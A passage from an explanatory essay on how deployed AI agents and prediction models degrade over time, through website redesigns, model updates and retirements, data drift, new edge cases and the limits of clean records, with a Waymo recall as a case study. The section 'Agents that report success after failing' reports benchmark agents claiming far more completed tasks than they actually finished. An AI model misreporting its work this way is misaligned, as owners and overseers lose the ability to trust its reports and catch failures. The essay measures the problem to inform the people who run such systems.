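where the loss measures how badly the agent imitates correct behaviour, B is the largest possible loss and |Θ| is the number of models that training could produce. More examples from the same version increase M, which shrinks the first square root but leaves the second as it was. Only more versions shrink the second, and going from one version to five cuts it by about 55%. B and |Θ| are so large in practice that the bound gives no usable number for the loss. Real designs also follow from one another and aren't random draws. Still, it explains why ten thousand more examples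 from today's website may do little to prepare an agent for next year's.

Retraining a model after each redesign can make it worse at handling designs it had already learned. When Ishmam and Marino trained two models on version 6 and then on version 1, the scores on version 6 fell. The researchers suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. This would be a problem for a company whose agent visits many suppliers' websites, because the suppliers don't all redesign their sites at the same time.

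All the agents in these comparisons used small open models, with at most 12 billion parameters. GPT-5 was used only as a teacher and was given the answers and a plan that people had refined, so TimeWarp doesn't measure how well a frontier agent copes with a redesign.

### Agents that report success after failing

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on larger models. It tested eight models, including several of the strongest of late 2025, on 149 tasks across ten purpose-built websites. It then repeated the tasks under six kinds of disturbance and measured the share of intermediate checkpoints each agent passed.

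Changing the text size and moving or rotating elements did moderate harm. GPT-5.2 fell from passing 55.5% of checkpoints to 49.1%, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 55.0% to 41.6%. The most harmful change left the pages looking the same, but some buttons now needed a double click, and a single click only selected them. GPT-5.2 then passed 23.4% of checkpoints and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 28.9%. Even when the page displayed a notice explaining the new rule, they passed only 29.0% and 39.0%. People passed every checkpoint in all conditions and needed less than one extra step on average to deal with the double click.

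GPT-5.2 used an average of 95.7 of the 100 permitted steps in the condition without a notice, up from 66.4 on the undisturbed sites. Some of its failures may come from running out of steps while it repeated an action that no longer worked. The disturbances are also artificial, since a real redesign would rarely replace single clicks with double clicks. A more likely change for the invoice agent is that the "Submit" button now saves a draft for someone else to release. Because the screen looks the same, the agent clicks and moves on, and the supplier doesn't get paid.

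Bai and colleagues also counted how often the agents claimed success. Claims already exceeded real successes on the undisturbed sites. After the clicks changed, real successes dropped sharply while claims stayed comparatively high, and in the worst case the agents claimed 5.3 successes for each real one. An owner whose dashboard counts the tasks the agent reports as done may therefore see little difference on the day the website changes.

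Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*, found a similar mismatch in newer models, on 152 tasks across six mock sites, including hotel search, rail tickets and groceries. Each site records what actually happens, for example which train the agent selected and whether the payment went through, and a task counts as solved if the required events are in the log. The size of the mismatch depends heavily on the harness, the program around the model that feeds it the page and carries out its actions. These are the results for one model, GPT-5.6-luna, with the last column worked out from the published rates:

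| Harness | Reported finished | Solved according to the log | Share of "finished" reports that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenManus | 100% | 59.2% | 41% |
| browser-use | 99.3% | 70.4% | 29% |
| Ouroboros, with fresh memory | 86.8% | 79.6% | 8% |
| OpenHands | 63.8% | 62.5% | 5% |

OpenManus and OpenHands solved about the same number of tasks. Emelyanov and colleagues ran each combination only once, and a three-point difference on 152 tasks could easily be chance. But OpenManus reported every task as finished, so its reports gave no information about which tasks had failed. With OpenHands, an owner who sent a person only the tasks not reported as finished would have caught most of the failures. The whole run cost $23.19 with OpenHands, compared with $3.04 with OpenManus.

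An agent can also solve a task without reporting that it has finished. OpenHands with Gemini-3.8-flash did this on 18 of the 87 tasks it solved. An owner who told the agent to retry every unreported task would risk paying some invoices twice.

WebPageBench can also display the same task with different controls, such as a pop-up calendar instead of a text field for the date. Emelyanov and colleagues haven't published separate scores for these variants, so their results don't show how newer models cope when a control changes. But some of the newer models they tested, like the models of 2025, gave unreliable reports of success.

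### When the model itself changes

The automation also depends on the rented model, which, unlike most dependencies, is involved in every decision. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, as *Confidently Wrong* documented. The best-known early study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The June version was far worse at telling whether numbers were prime, and less of its code ran without edits. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

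Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured behaviour rather than capability. All the numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answers "prime" would get full marks and one that always answers "not prime" would get none, though neither can distinguish primes from other numbers. The June version had also started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which the test didn't remove before trying to run the code.

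Their objection is a good answer to the claim that GPT-4 had lost abilities, but it is little help to someone whose automation depends on the old behaviour. If the invoice agent's model used to return an amount as 1250.00 and now returns $1,250.00, the accounting program may reject every payment, even though the model reads invoices as well as before.

A better model can also do harm that its average score doesn't show. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies models that judge how relevant a document is to a search query. It counts a regression whenever the old model agreed with the human label and the new one doesn't. It finds regressions across model families and concludes that a new version isn't a "drop-in" replacement for an old one.

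Suppose a new model lowers the invoice agent's errors from 20 a week to 15 by fixing 12 old errors and adding 7 new ones. The company is better off on average, but seven invoices a week now go wrong that used to go right. Staff may well have stopped checking invoices of that type long ago because the agent always handled them well. Going back to the old model wouldn't be safe either, because it would remove the 7 new errors but restore the 12 old ones. That is 12 regressions relative to the new model, compared with the 7 the upgrade caused. The study found this pattern in its own data where the upgrade had been a success.

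The prompt also affects the number of regressions. One of the study's two prompts made the model follow a rigid sequence of steps, and it led to much higher regression rates than the other in nearly all model families. The suggested explanation is that a small change at any step can alter the final answer. If a new model agrees with the old one 99% of the time at each of six independent steps, it agrees on all six only 94% of the time. An invoice agent that runs several checks in a row faces the same risk. However, regression rates fell as one model was successively refined, so minor updates may cause fewer problems than major ones.

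### When a provider retires the model

A company can avoid these regressions by staying on the old model, but only until the provider switches it off. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), from a company with more than a dozen products built on language models, puts the cycle of retirement and replacement at roughly 12 months. In the earlier arithmetic, one break a year is as many as five ordinary dependencies cause together. Retirement also happens on a set date, so an agent whose model is switched off in month 12 cannot run unchanged for two years, however stable its other dependencies are.

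*When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, shows that people often don't prepare for a model's retirement even when the date is announced in advance. Four in five of the genuine migrations away from retired models happened after the model had stopped working, and the share was larger where the provider had given less notice. Companies with paying customers may well be more careful than open-source maintainers. But the invoice agent's builder has moved on to another project, so it isn't obvious who at that company would read the provider's notice.

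*When the Model Retires* also found that the failures were often quiet, even though a retired model no longer answers at all. A program might, for example, catch the error and carry on with a default. If the invoice agent treats a missing answer from its fraud check as "no fraud found", payments continue without the check.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* explains that a prompt and a model are coupled, so a fair test of a new model needs a prompt adapted to it. Suppose the invoice agent's old model hardly ever referred doubtful invoices to a person, so its builder added "When in any doubt, refer" to the prompt. A new model that follows instructions more literally might then refer 200 invoices a week. It would look like a bad replacement, but without that sentence in the prompt it might be better than the old model. To find out, the company has to adjust the prompt for each candidate model,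 run the model on invoices with known answers, and compare errors, cost and speed. It has to finish before the old model is shut down, because after that it can no longer run the two side by side.

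## How quickly do deployed AI systems get worse?

When a provider retires a model, the automation built on it stops on a known date. Other kinds of decline have no set date, so researchers have to leave a system unchanged and compare its results over months or years to find them. They have mostly done this with prediction models, which estimate a single number or probability, such as tomorrow's temperature or a patient's risk of dying. These models are much simpler than the invoice agent, so their rates of decline don't apply directly to it.

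### What the 91% figure counts

A widely quoted figure is that 91% of AI models get worse with age. It comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which tested four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs. The datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel.

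None of these models was in use anywhere. Vela and colleagues simulated deployments by picking a random launch date t0, training a model on the year before it, and testing the model at launch and again dT days later. They then compared the mean squared error (MSE) at the two dates:

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t0 + dT) / MSE(t0)

A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled, so a typical prediction misses by about 41% more than at launch.

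The paper doesn't state how far this ratio had to rise before a pair counted as degraded, so a slight worsening may count as much as a collapse. Flights and stocks make up 104 of the 128 pairs. Airports share airlines and storms, and stocks share a market, so the 128 pairs are far from independent. On the other hand, Vela and colleagues left out datasets with abrupt changes, so their sample lacks many of the events that would do the most damage. The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how many deployed systems will decline. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI tools for examining tissue samples, makes the same point about its own field.

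On one of the weather datasets, a neural network predicted accurately for a year and then began to fail, while a linear regression stayed accurate throughout. Both models were trained on the same data and predicted the same weather, so a change in the data is not enough to predict whether a particular model will get worse.

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on older data and tested them on newer data for six tasks. With ordinary training, scores were 4 to 18.5 points lower on later years than on the training years. The smallest drop was for identifying land use in satellite images, and the largest was for identifying the gender of pupils in American yearbook portraits. The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the published scores for ordinary training give an average drop of 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores. Yao and colleagues accepted only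 datasets on which performance dropped gradually, so their benchmark can't show how common such drops are. Even on these datasets, scores didn't always keep falling as the test data got newer. Models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on those from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986.

### Separating age from a difficult year

A model that does badly in its fifth year may be too old, or the fifth year may simply be hard to predict. *Drift Happens* (2026) separates the two by training models up to many different cutoff dates. If M(i, j) is the score in period j of a model trained up to period i, the average score at age ℓ is

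F(ℓ) = the average of M(i, i + ℓ) over all i.

A difficult year now lowers the scores of models of several ages instead of only the oldest.

Another solution is to compare the old model with one trained in the year of the test. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) does this for models that predict suicide risk. It measures the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome higher than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on pooled data had an AUROC 5.1% lower than its newly trained counterpart after two years and 12.1% lower after eight. Over eight years, the two worst methods lost more than 17%, while another lost only 5.2%, mainly because it was weak to begin with. A slow decline is therefore a reason to prefer a model only if the model is also good enough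 at launch.

A deployed model can perform as well as it did at the start and still do worse than a retrained one. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on records from 2016 and 2017 had an AUROC of 0.860 on those records and averaged 0.875 over the next six years. But a version retrained every six months averaged 0.893, so the hospital would have lost some predictive performance by leaving the model alone.

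### Models followed for months or years

The largest of these studies concerns a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients likely to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, examined 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans between 2016 and 2021. They applied the original formula to every year, including those before the score went into use in January 2019. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. Performance had not changed significantly between 2016 and 2018.

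Most of this fall happened because the outcome became less common, dropping from 3.76% to 2.97% of all veterans. The score always flags the top tenth of patients, so when fewer patients get seriously ill, more of the flags are false alarms. The published rates show that the flagged tenth contained about 48% of the patients with the outcome in both years. If that proportion had stayed exactly the same, the share of correct flags would still have fallen to 14.4%. The AUROC was also stable, so although staff had more false alarms to deal with, the model ranked patients about as well as before.

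Kolla and colleagues link the drift to the Covid-19 pandemic, but the pandemic probably explains only part of the fall in the share of correct flags. That share had already dropped to 15.7% for scores from December 2019, whose 90-day outcomes were complete by March 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached American hospitals.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems in live use for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. Besides AUROC, the study reports the calibration slope, which shows whether predicted risks match real frequencies. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means the model's high risks are too high relative to its low ones. Each cell below gives the values before launch, in the first six months and afterwards.

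| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: deterioration of inpatients | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk estimated from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In their first six months, systems A and B still ranked patients almost as well as before, but their risk estimates were already inaccurate. Inaccurate estimates matter wherever a fixed threshold triggers an action. If the invoice agent refers every invoice with an estimated fraud risk above 5%, and its estimates double while their order stays the same, it will refer many more invoices without being any better at telling fraudulent invoices from legitimate ones.

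Part of the drop in performance from validation to live use may be a one-off loss, because live records are often messier than test data. The further decline after six months is better evidence of ageing, but system C's AUROC hardly declined. The study has a single author and covers anonymous systems in one healthcare organisation, so outsiders can't easily check it.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) replayed five years of past records from a children's hospital in Perth. The model estimated each patient's chance of admission, and the sum of these chances predicted how many beds the hospital would need that day. Without retraining, the model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. The average error in its daily bed forecast worsened much more, from 2.7 to 10.6 beds, in a hospital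 that admitted about 38 emergency patients a day. A model retrained every week had an average error of 1.8 beds in 2024.

Other systems can get worse much faster. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. Without retraining, its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks, which is worse than random guessing. The drop was roughly 30 times the Perth model's yearly loss. Retraining every quarter largely restored the classifier's performance.

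*DRIFT* (2026) studies models that detect web addresses malware generates to contact its operators. Models trained on 2017 data missed a substantial share of the addresses from later years, and models trained as recently as 2023 got rapidly worse within one or two years. Malware authors have a strong reason to change whatever the detectors have learned to recognise, as do the forgers who target the invoice company.

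A typical rate of decline for AI systems in general would therefore be of little use to an owner. Results from a similar task in a similar setting would be more useful, but even those are sometimes not enough. *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning*, which uses measurements of bacteria to predict whether antibiotics will work against them, found that AUROC fell within 6 to 12 months. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* also predicts resistance, but found little evidence of change from 2022 to 2023.

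### Gradual, sudden, seasonal and more variable errors

Kopanitsa's four systems declined gradually, but most of the Perth model's decline came after January 2022, when Western Australia had its largest wave of Covid-19. Until then, the model's inputs had changed only modestly. An average yearly rate of decline would therefore not describe any of the five years well.

A system's performance can drop suddenly without a visible cause. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) tested a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile phone company. The test used six-month periods, each starting a month after the last. In the second period, the model found nearly the same share of the customers who left, but many more of its warnings were wrong. The study's indicators of changed or missing data didn't explain the drop.

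Seasonal decline reverses itself. Vela and colleagues found a 365-day cycle in the errors of some models for flights and clinics, although the raw data had no obvious seasonal pattern. On the weather data, a neural network trained on three months had a stronger error cycle, with higher peaks, than one trained on a full year. If a company launches an invoice agent in March and checks it in December, when suppliers rush to bill before the year ends, it may mistake a seasonal peak in errors for permanent decline. Comparing one December with the next would avoid this mistake.

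Errors can also become more variable while their typical level stays low. Vela and colleagues found that, for some models, the gap between the best and worst quarters of their results widened as the models aged. The invoice company would average 20 errors a week whether it had 20 every week or a repeating cycle of four weeks with 5 errors and one with 80. The second pattern is much harder on the people who correct the payments.

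An average can hide a sudden failure completely. Suppose a large supplier changes its billing, and 5% of all invoices now arrive in a form that the agent always gets wrong. On the other 95% it is still right 98% of the time, so its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 0% = 93.1%.

The agent is as accurate as ever on 950 invoices a week but mishandles all 50 from the supplier. A manager who sees only the overall figure of 93.1% may conclude that the agent has become slightly less reliable on every invoice. If the dashboard shows a 12-week average, the failure also looks gradual, because the average falls by about 0.4 points a week for 12 weeks. By the time it reaches 93.1%, the agent has mishandled 600 of the supplier's invoices.

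Averaging over many systems can also make sudden declines look gradual. For example, 100 companies might run identical agents that each make 20 errors a week at launch. Changes hit each company at random, four times a year on average, and each change permanently adds 10 errors a week. The average across companies rises in a straight line, to 30 errors a week after three months and 40 after six. Yet after three months, about 37 of the companies have had no change and still make 20 errors a week. *Drift Happens* averages over many training dates, which removes the effect of a difficult year but can also turn abrupt breaks into a smooth curve.

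### Models that held up, and declines that weren't real

Some models barely get worse during the period researchers study. *A Machine Learning Approach for Estimating Person Counts Using Anonymous WiFi Data* estimated how many people were in a university library, and its weekly error showed no upward trend over four months. Four months is short, but the veterans' risk score also performed consistently from 2016 to 2018, and some of Vela and colleagues' models for clinics and weather did so for several years.

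Retraining doesn't always help. In the bloodstream-infection study, the original model, a version retrained from scratch and a version updated with 2022 data all gave similar results in 2023. Rates of antibiotic resistance had been fairly stable, so there was probably little new to learn. In the Perth study, the average error over the five years was 4.1 beds with retraining every year and 3.9 with retraining every two years. When a model is retrained can matter more than how often, because a model retrained shortly before a major change is out of date almost immediately.

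Other declines come from comparing results for different groups of people. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest drop in AUROC when a hospital put a model that predicts deaths after surgery into use. But the original data covered both inpatients and outpatients, while the new evaluation covered only inpatients. Outpatients usually have minor operations and rarely die, so a model can easily rank them below the sickest inpatients. Removing them would probably lower the AUROC even if the model judged each patient as well as before.

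A fault in the measuring software can distort a trend by much more than this. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) tests automated decisions about students. In an early run, accuracy seemed to rise from 8.6% on day 14 of the semester to more than 90% by the end, but the rise came from a defect in how the software exported its results. In the corrected run, accuracy fell from 99.8% to about 95%.

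A model can also appear to get worse when its predictions are performative, meaning that they change the outcomes they predict. If staff act on a warning and prevent a patient's deterioration, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. These apparent errors can become more common as staff learn to respond to the model.

The number of errors that people find also depends on how much they check. If the invoice company audits a tenth of its payments, it will find about 2 of the 20 weekly errors. If it later audits half, it will find about 10. Recorded errors will rise fivefold even though the agent makes as many as before.

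### What is known about language-model agents

Two papers from 2026 have titles that promise direct evidence about agents, but neither measures how an unchanged agent performs as the months pass.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, by Mittal, concerns the length of a task. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing H steps is

P(success) = r^H.

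Mittal tested nine models in 10,664 runs on artificial tasks. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain in which each tool call revealed where to look next. DeepSeek-V3 completed every chain with two or four links, but only 67% of those with eight and 27% of those with sixteen. The models were mostly small or from earlier generations, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so newer ones may well succeed on longer tasks.

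The formula includes the number of steps but not the date. If the invoice agent needs six steps and gets each one right 99.66% of the time, it handles 98% of invoices correctly. A year later, the formula still predicts 98% for the same six steps unless r has changed, and Mittal didn't measure r on different dates. Agents could therefore "rot" quickly within a run without getting any worse over a year.

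Mittal's projections for longer tasks need caution. The paper gives an average r of 0.61 and projects 42% success at eight steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. A few nearly perfect combinations of model and task could raise the average success rate well above 2%, but the 42% doesn't follow from 0.61 alone.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) covers long periods and projects a 42% fall in task success. It is based on 847 simulated workflows in which several agents work together for the equivalent of 3 to 18 months. Success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones, a difference of 36.7 percentage points, or 42% in relative terms. The comparison is between two groups of simulated systems with similar numbers of interactions, rather than the same system before and after it declined.

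Rath sorted the systems into these groups with a "stability index" that combines 12 measures, including how often people have to step in and how errors cluster. A system with many failures is therefore more likely to be classed as drifting, so the finding that drifting systems fail more and need more human help partly follows from how the groups were defined. The agents' behaviour also comes from a simulation, so the size of the effect depends on the simulation's assumptions.

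The suggested mechanism may still be real. Rath proposes that old messages fill an agent's context, the text the model reads before each reply, and that its earlier mistakes then influence its later work. An agent that keeps one conversation going for months could suffer from this, but the invoice agent wouldn't if it starts each invoice with a fresh context. It would still be exposed to the changes in rules, inputs and software, which Rath's simulation doesn't measure.

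To measure how quickly a frozen agent gets worse, researchers would have to keep its prompt, tools and model version fixed and give it a random sample of new invoices every month. People who know the current rules would decide the right outcome for each invoice. Rerunning the invoices from launch, and marking the results by the rules in force at the time, would help show whether the software or the rented model had changed. Comparing the frozen agent with an updated one on the same new invoices would show how much of any decline came from the frozen agent being out of date and how much from the invoices getting harder. The frozen agent could work on copies, so that its mistakes cost the company nothing. But providers replace models about once a year, so such a study might have to end after 12 months.

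The causes described earlier suggest that its results would change more in sudden steps than gradually. When the approval limit drops, for example, the invoice agent's weekly errors jump from 20 to 80 and stay there until somebody updates the agent or something else changes. The useful numbers for an owner are how often such changes happen and how many invoices each one affects. A monthly decay rate combines the two, and the owner can't use it to predict whether the next change will come tomorrow or in a year.

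## Why do new edge cases keep appearing?

Even if the invoice company updates its agent promptly after every change of rule, software and model, it will still receive invoices that nobody planned for. Some belong to rare types that were possible from the start, such as the credit note that one supplier sends once a month. Others could not have existed at launch. For example, if a government imposes a new import duty, a supplier may bill it as a separate line that matches nothing in the purchase order. Unfamiliar invoices of the first kind turn up less often as experience grows, but the second kind will keep appearing for as long as the company's surroundings change.

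### Rare cases that were possible from the start

The company can use its past invoices to estimate how often it will meet a type it hasn't met before. I. J. Good published the method in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953) and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking. If n invoices have arrived, and N1 types have occurred exactly once among them, then

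P(next invoice is of an unseen type) ≈ N1 / n

If we set aside any one of the n invoices, its type is missing from the other n − 1 only if it was the sole example of that type. This is true of N1 of the n invoices. As long as all invoices come independently from the same distribution, the chance that the next invoice is of a new type is therefore about N1/n.

Suppose the company receives 10,000 invoices in its first ten weeks and sorts them into 120 types, 60 of which have occurred only once. The chance that the next invoice is of a new type is 60/10,000, or 0.6%, which means about six such invoices a week. The agent may still handle some of them correctly. This estimate also depends on what the company counts as a type, because splitting "credit note" into several types would raise the number that have occurred only once.

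How fast this rate falls depends on how the number of types grows. Linguists have found that the number of different words in a long text grows roughly as a power of its length, often near the square root. If the number of invoice types grows as the square root, the company will have seen 1.2√n types after n invoices, and the chance that the next invoice is of a new type is the slope of that curve, 0.6/√n.

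| Invoices so far | Time since launch | Types seen | New types a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 weeks | 120 | 6 |
| 40,000 | 40 weeks | 240 | 3 |
| 160,000 | 3 years | 480 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 years | 1,200 | 0.6 |

If the number of different types of case grows with the square root of the number of cases handled, handling four times as many cases only halves the rate at which new types appear. This growth pattern is an assumption, and a company with a few regular suppliers might run out of new types much sooner. It could tell this was happening from its own records, because hardly any type would have occurred only once.

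The estimate fails when the distribution changes. Suppose the company buys a foreign firm, and from Monday 200 of its 1,000 weekly invoices come from that firm's suppliers. If a tenth of these are of unseen types, the company gets about 25 invoices of new types that week instead of six. On the Friday before, N1/n is still 0.6%, because it is calculated only from invoices that have already arrived. By the end of the week, 2.5% of the week's invoices have been of new types, but N1/n has risen only to about 0.75% because it still includes the 10,000 old invoices. Using only recent invoices makes the estimate react faster, but it is then based on less data.

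### Cases that a change creates

Now assume that changes in the company's surroundings create two more types a week. After 40 weeks, three new types a week come from the tail, meaning the rare types that were always possible, and two come from change. If the company takes two weeks on average to fix each one, the number waiting for a fix is the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait:

5 types a week × 2 weeks = 10 types

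This relation, called Little's law in queueing theory, holds whatever order the company fixes the edge cases in. As the tail produces new cases more slowly, the number of unfixed cases will fall towards four, but it won't go below that unless the company makes repairs faster or its surroundings change less.

If nobody fixes anything, the unfixed types accumulate. Over the next 52 weeks the company goes from 40,000 invoices to 92,000, so the tail contributes

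1.2√92,000 − 1.2√40,000 ≈ 364 − 240 = 124 types.

Change contributes 2 × 52 = 104, for a total of 228.

That total is a poor guide to how many errors the agent will make. As long as the distribution stays the same, an unchanged agent makes as many errors on average in week 90 as in week 1, because all the rare types were already possible in week 1. The 124 tail types are also very rare. Types the company has never seen account for three invoices a week at week 40 and about two at week 92. The 124 types discovered in between therefore account for only about one invoice a week, so a year spent fixing them would by then prevent at most one error a week.

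If each of the 104 types that change creates brings one invoice every four weeks, and the agent mishandles them all, they add 26 errors a week by the end of the year, raising the weekly total from 20 to 46. A company with little time for repairs should usually start with the types that recur most, unless a rare type, such as a forged invoice for $200,000, costs a lot each time.

### When the stock of faults is finite

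Software engineers have long used reliability-growth models to predict how many faults remain in a program. One of the best known comes from Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto's *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures* (1979). The expected number of faults that testers have found by time t is

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt))

where a is the expected total number of faults and b is the rate at which each remaining fault comes to light. New faults appear at the rate b(a − m(t)), so every discovery leaves fewer to find.

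After ten weeks, the invoice company had found 120 types of edge case and was still finding six new ones a week. A Goel-Okumoto curve with a ≈ 168 and b ≈ 0.126 per week matches both numbers exactly, and so does the square-root curve.

| Week | Goel-Okumoto: types found | Goel-Okumoto: new a week | Square root: types found | Square root: new a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 78 | 11 | 85 | 8 |
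| 10 | 120 | 6 | 120 | 6 |
| 40 | 167 | 0.1 | 240 | 3 |
| 92 | 168 | 0 | 364 | 2 |

In week 10 the company could hardly tell from its records which curve it was on. The curves give 78 and 85 types in week 5, a difference that could easily be chance. But on the Goel-Okumoto curve only 48 types remain, and by week 40 a new one appears about every seven weeks. A manager who trusted this curve might reasonably let the maintenance contract lapse. Neither curve includes the two types a week that come from change.

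It is sensible to assume a finite stock of faults when a program has a fixed specification and testers run it in a steady way before release. Some later models let the stock grow, for example because repairs introduce new faults. For the invoice agent, that growth would depend on new suppliers, duties and forgeries. The company can't infer which ones will appear next year from this year's list of faults.

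### What a clean record proves

For the most serious failures, an owner may have only a record with no failures in it. If each case fails independently with probability p, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, an owner who has seen n cases without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. If the invoice agent handles 1,000 invoices in a week without paying a forger, the rate of such payments could still be as high as 0.3%, or three a week. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 invoices without such a payment, which would take nearly six years.

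Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars are no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 3/(1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

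Both calculations assume that the system stays the same. After a software update, the earlier miles are evidence about the previous version. They rarely become irrelevant, since most of the software is usually unchanged, but the owner can't use the rule of three to work out how many still count. That depends on whether the update affects the behaviour in question, which engineers may not know.

### School buses and a software update

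Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has had this problem on public roads. Its cars must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, explains why some of the cars stopped and then drove on.

Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to the report, this design led cars to pass school buses only after a release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software could now wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to clear the road. School buses and the law had not changed, but an older part of the software responded badly to Waymo's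 change in another part.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo sent out a fix between November 5 and 17 and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. A software recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and doesn't require the cars to go back to a garage. Waymo knew of 12 traffic tickets for this behaviour and no collisions.

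Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the repair, even though Waymo had engineers and a safety committee working on the problem. The two-week average in the invoice example may therefore be too short for hard cases.

Kalra and Paddock's test would have taken too long to help in the eleven weeks between the August release and the start of the fix. For the 3,067 cars to drive 275 million miles in that time, each would have had to cover about 1,160 miles a day, or 48 miles an hour without stopping. A company that updates its software every few months can't use this test to show that each version is safe before the next one replaces it.

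The incidents continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The autumn incidents resulted from how the software weighed two duties, but the immediate cause here was the worker's wrong answer, so a test that replayed the autumn incidents could easily have missed it. Human drivers often break this rule too, and five other vehicles passed the same bus.

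Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. By the time Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so, the district had counted 19 incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, this time for 2,895 vehicles. The agency did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

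That majority doesn't show that the fix failed, because the fault had been on the road for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards was close to a year. Comparing incidents per encounter with a school bus before and after the fix would be more informative. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which suggests improvement, although citations also depend on where cameras and police are. NHTSA hasn't yet reached a conclusion.

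### The San Francisco blackout

The other well-documented failure of December 2025 involved a situation that Waymo's cars could already handle. On December 20 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before going, and waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

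A small rise in demand can overwhelm such a system. Suppose, with invented figures, that remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. At 8 requests a minute, the cars rarely wait long. At 12, the backlog grows by two every minute, so after an hour 120 requests are waiting and a new one takes 12 minutes to reach the front. Cars that wait for an answer, as their designers intended, can then block a junction for several minutes.

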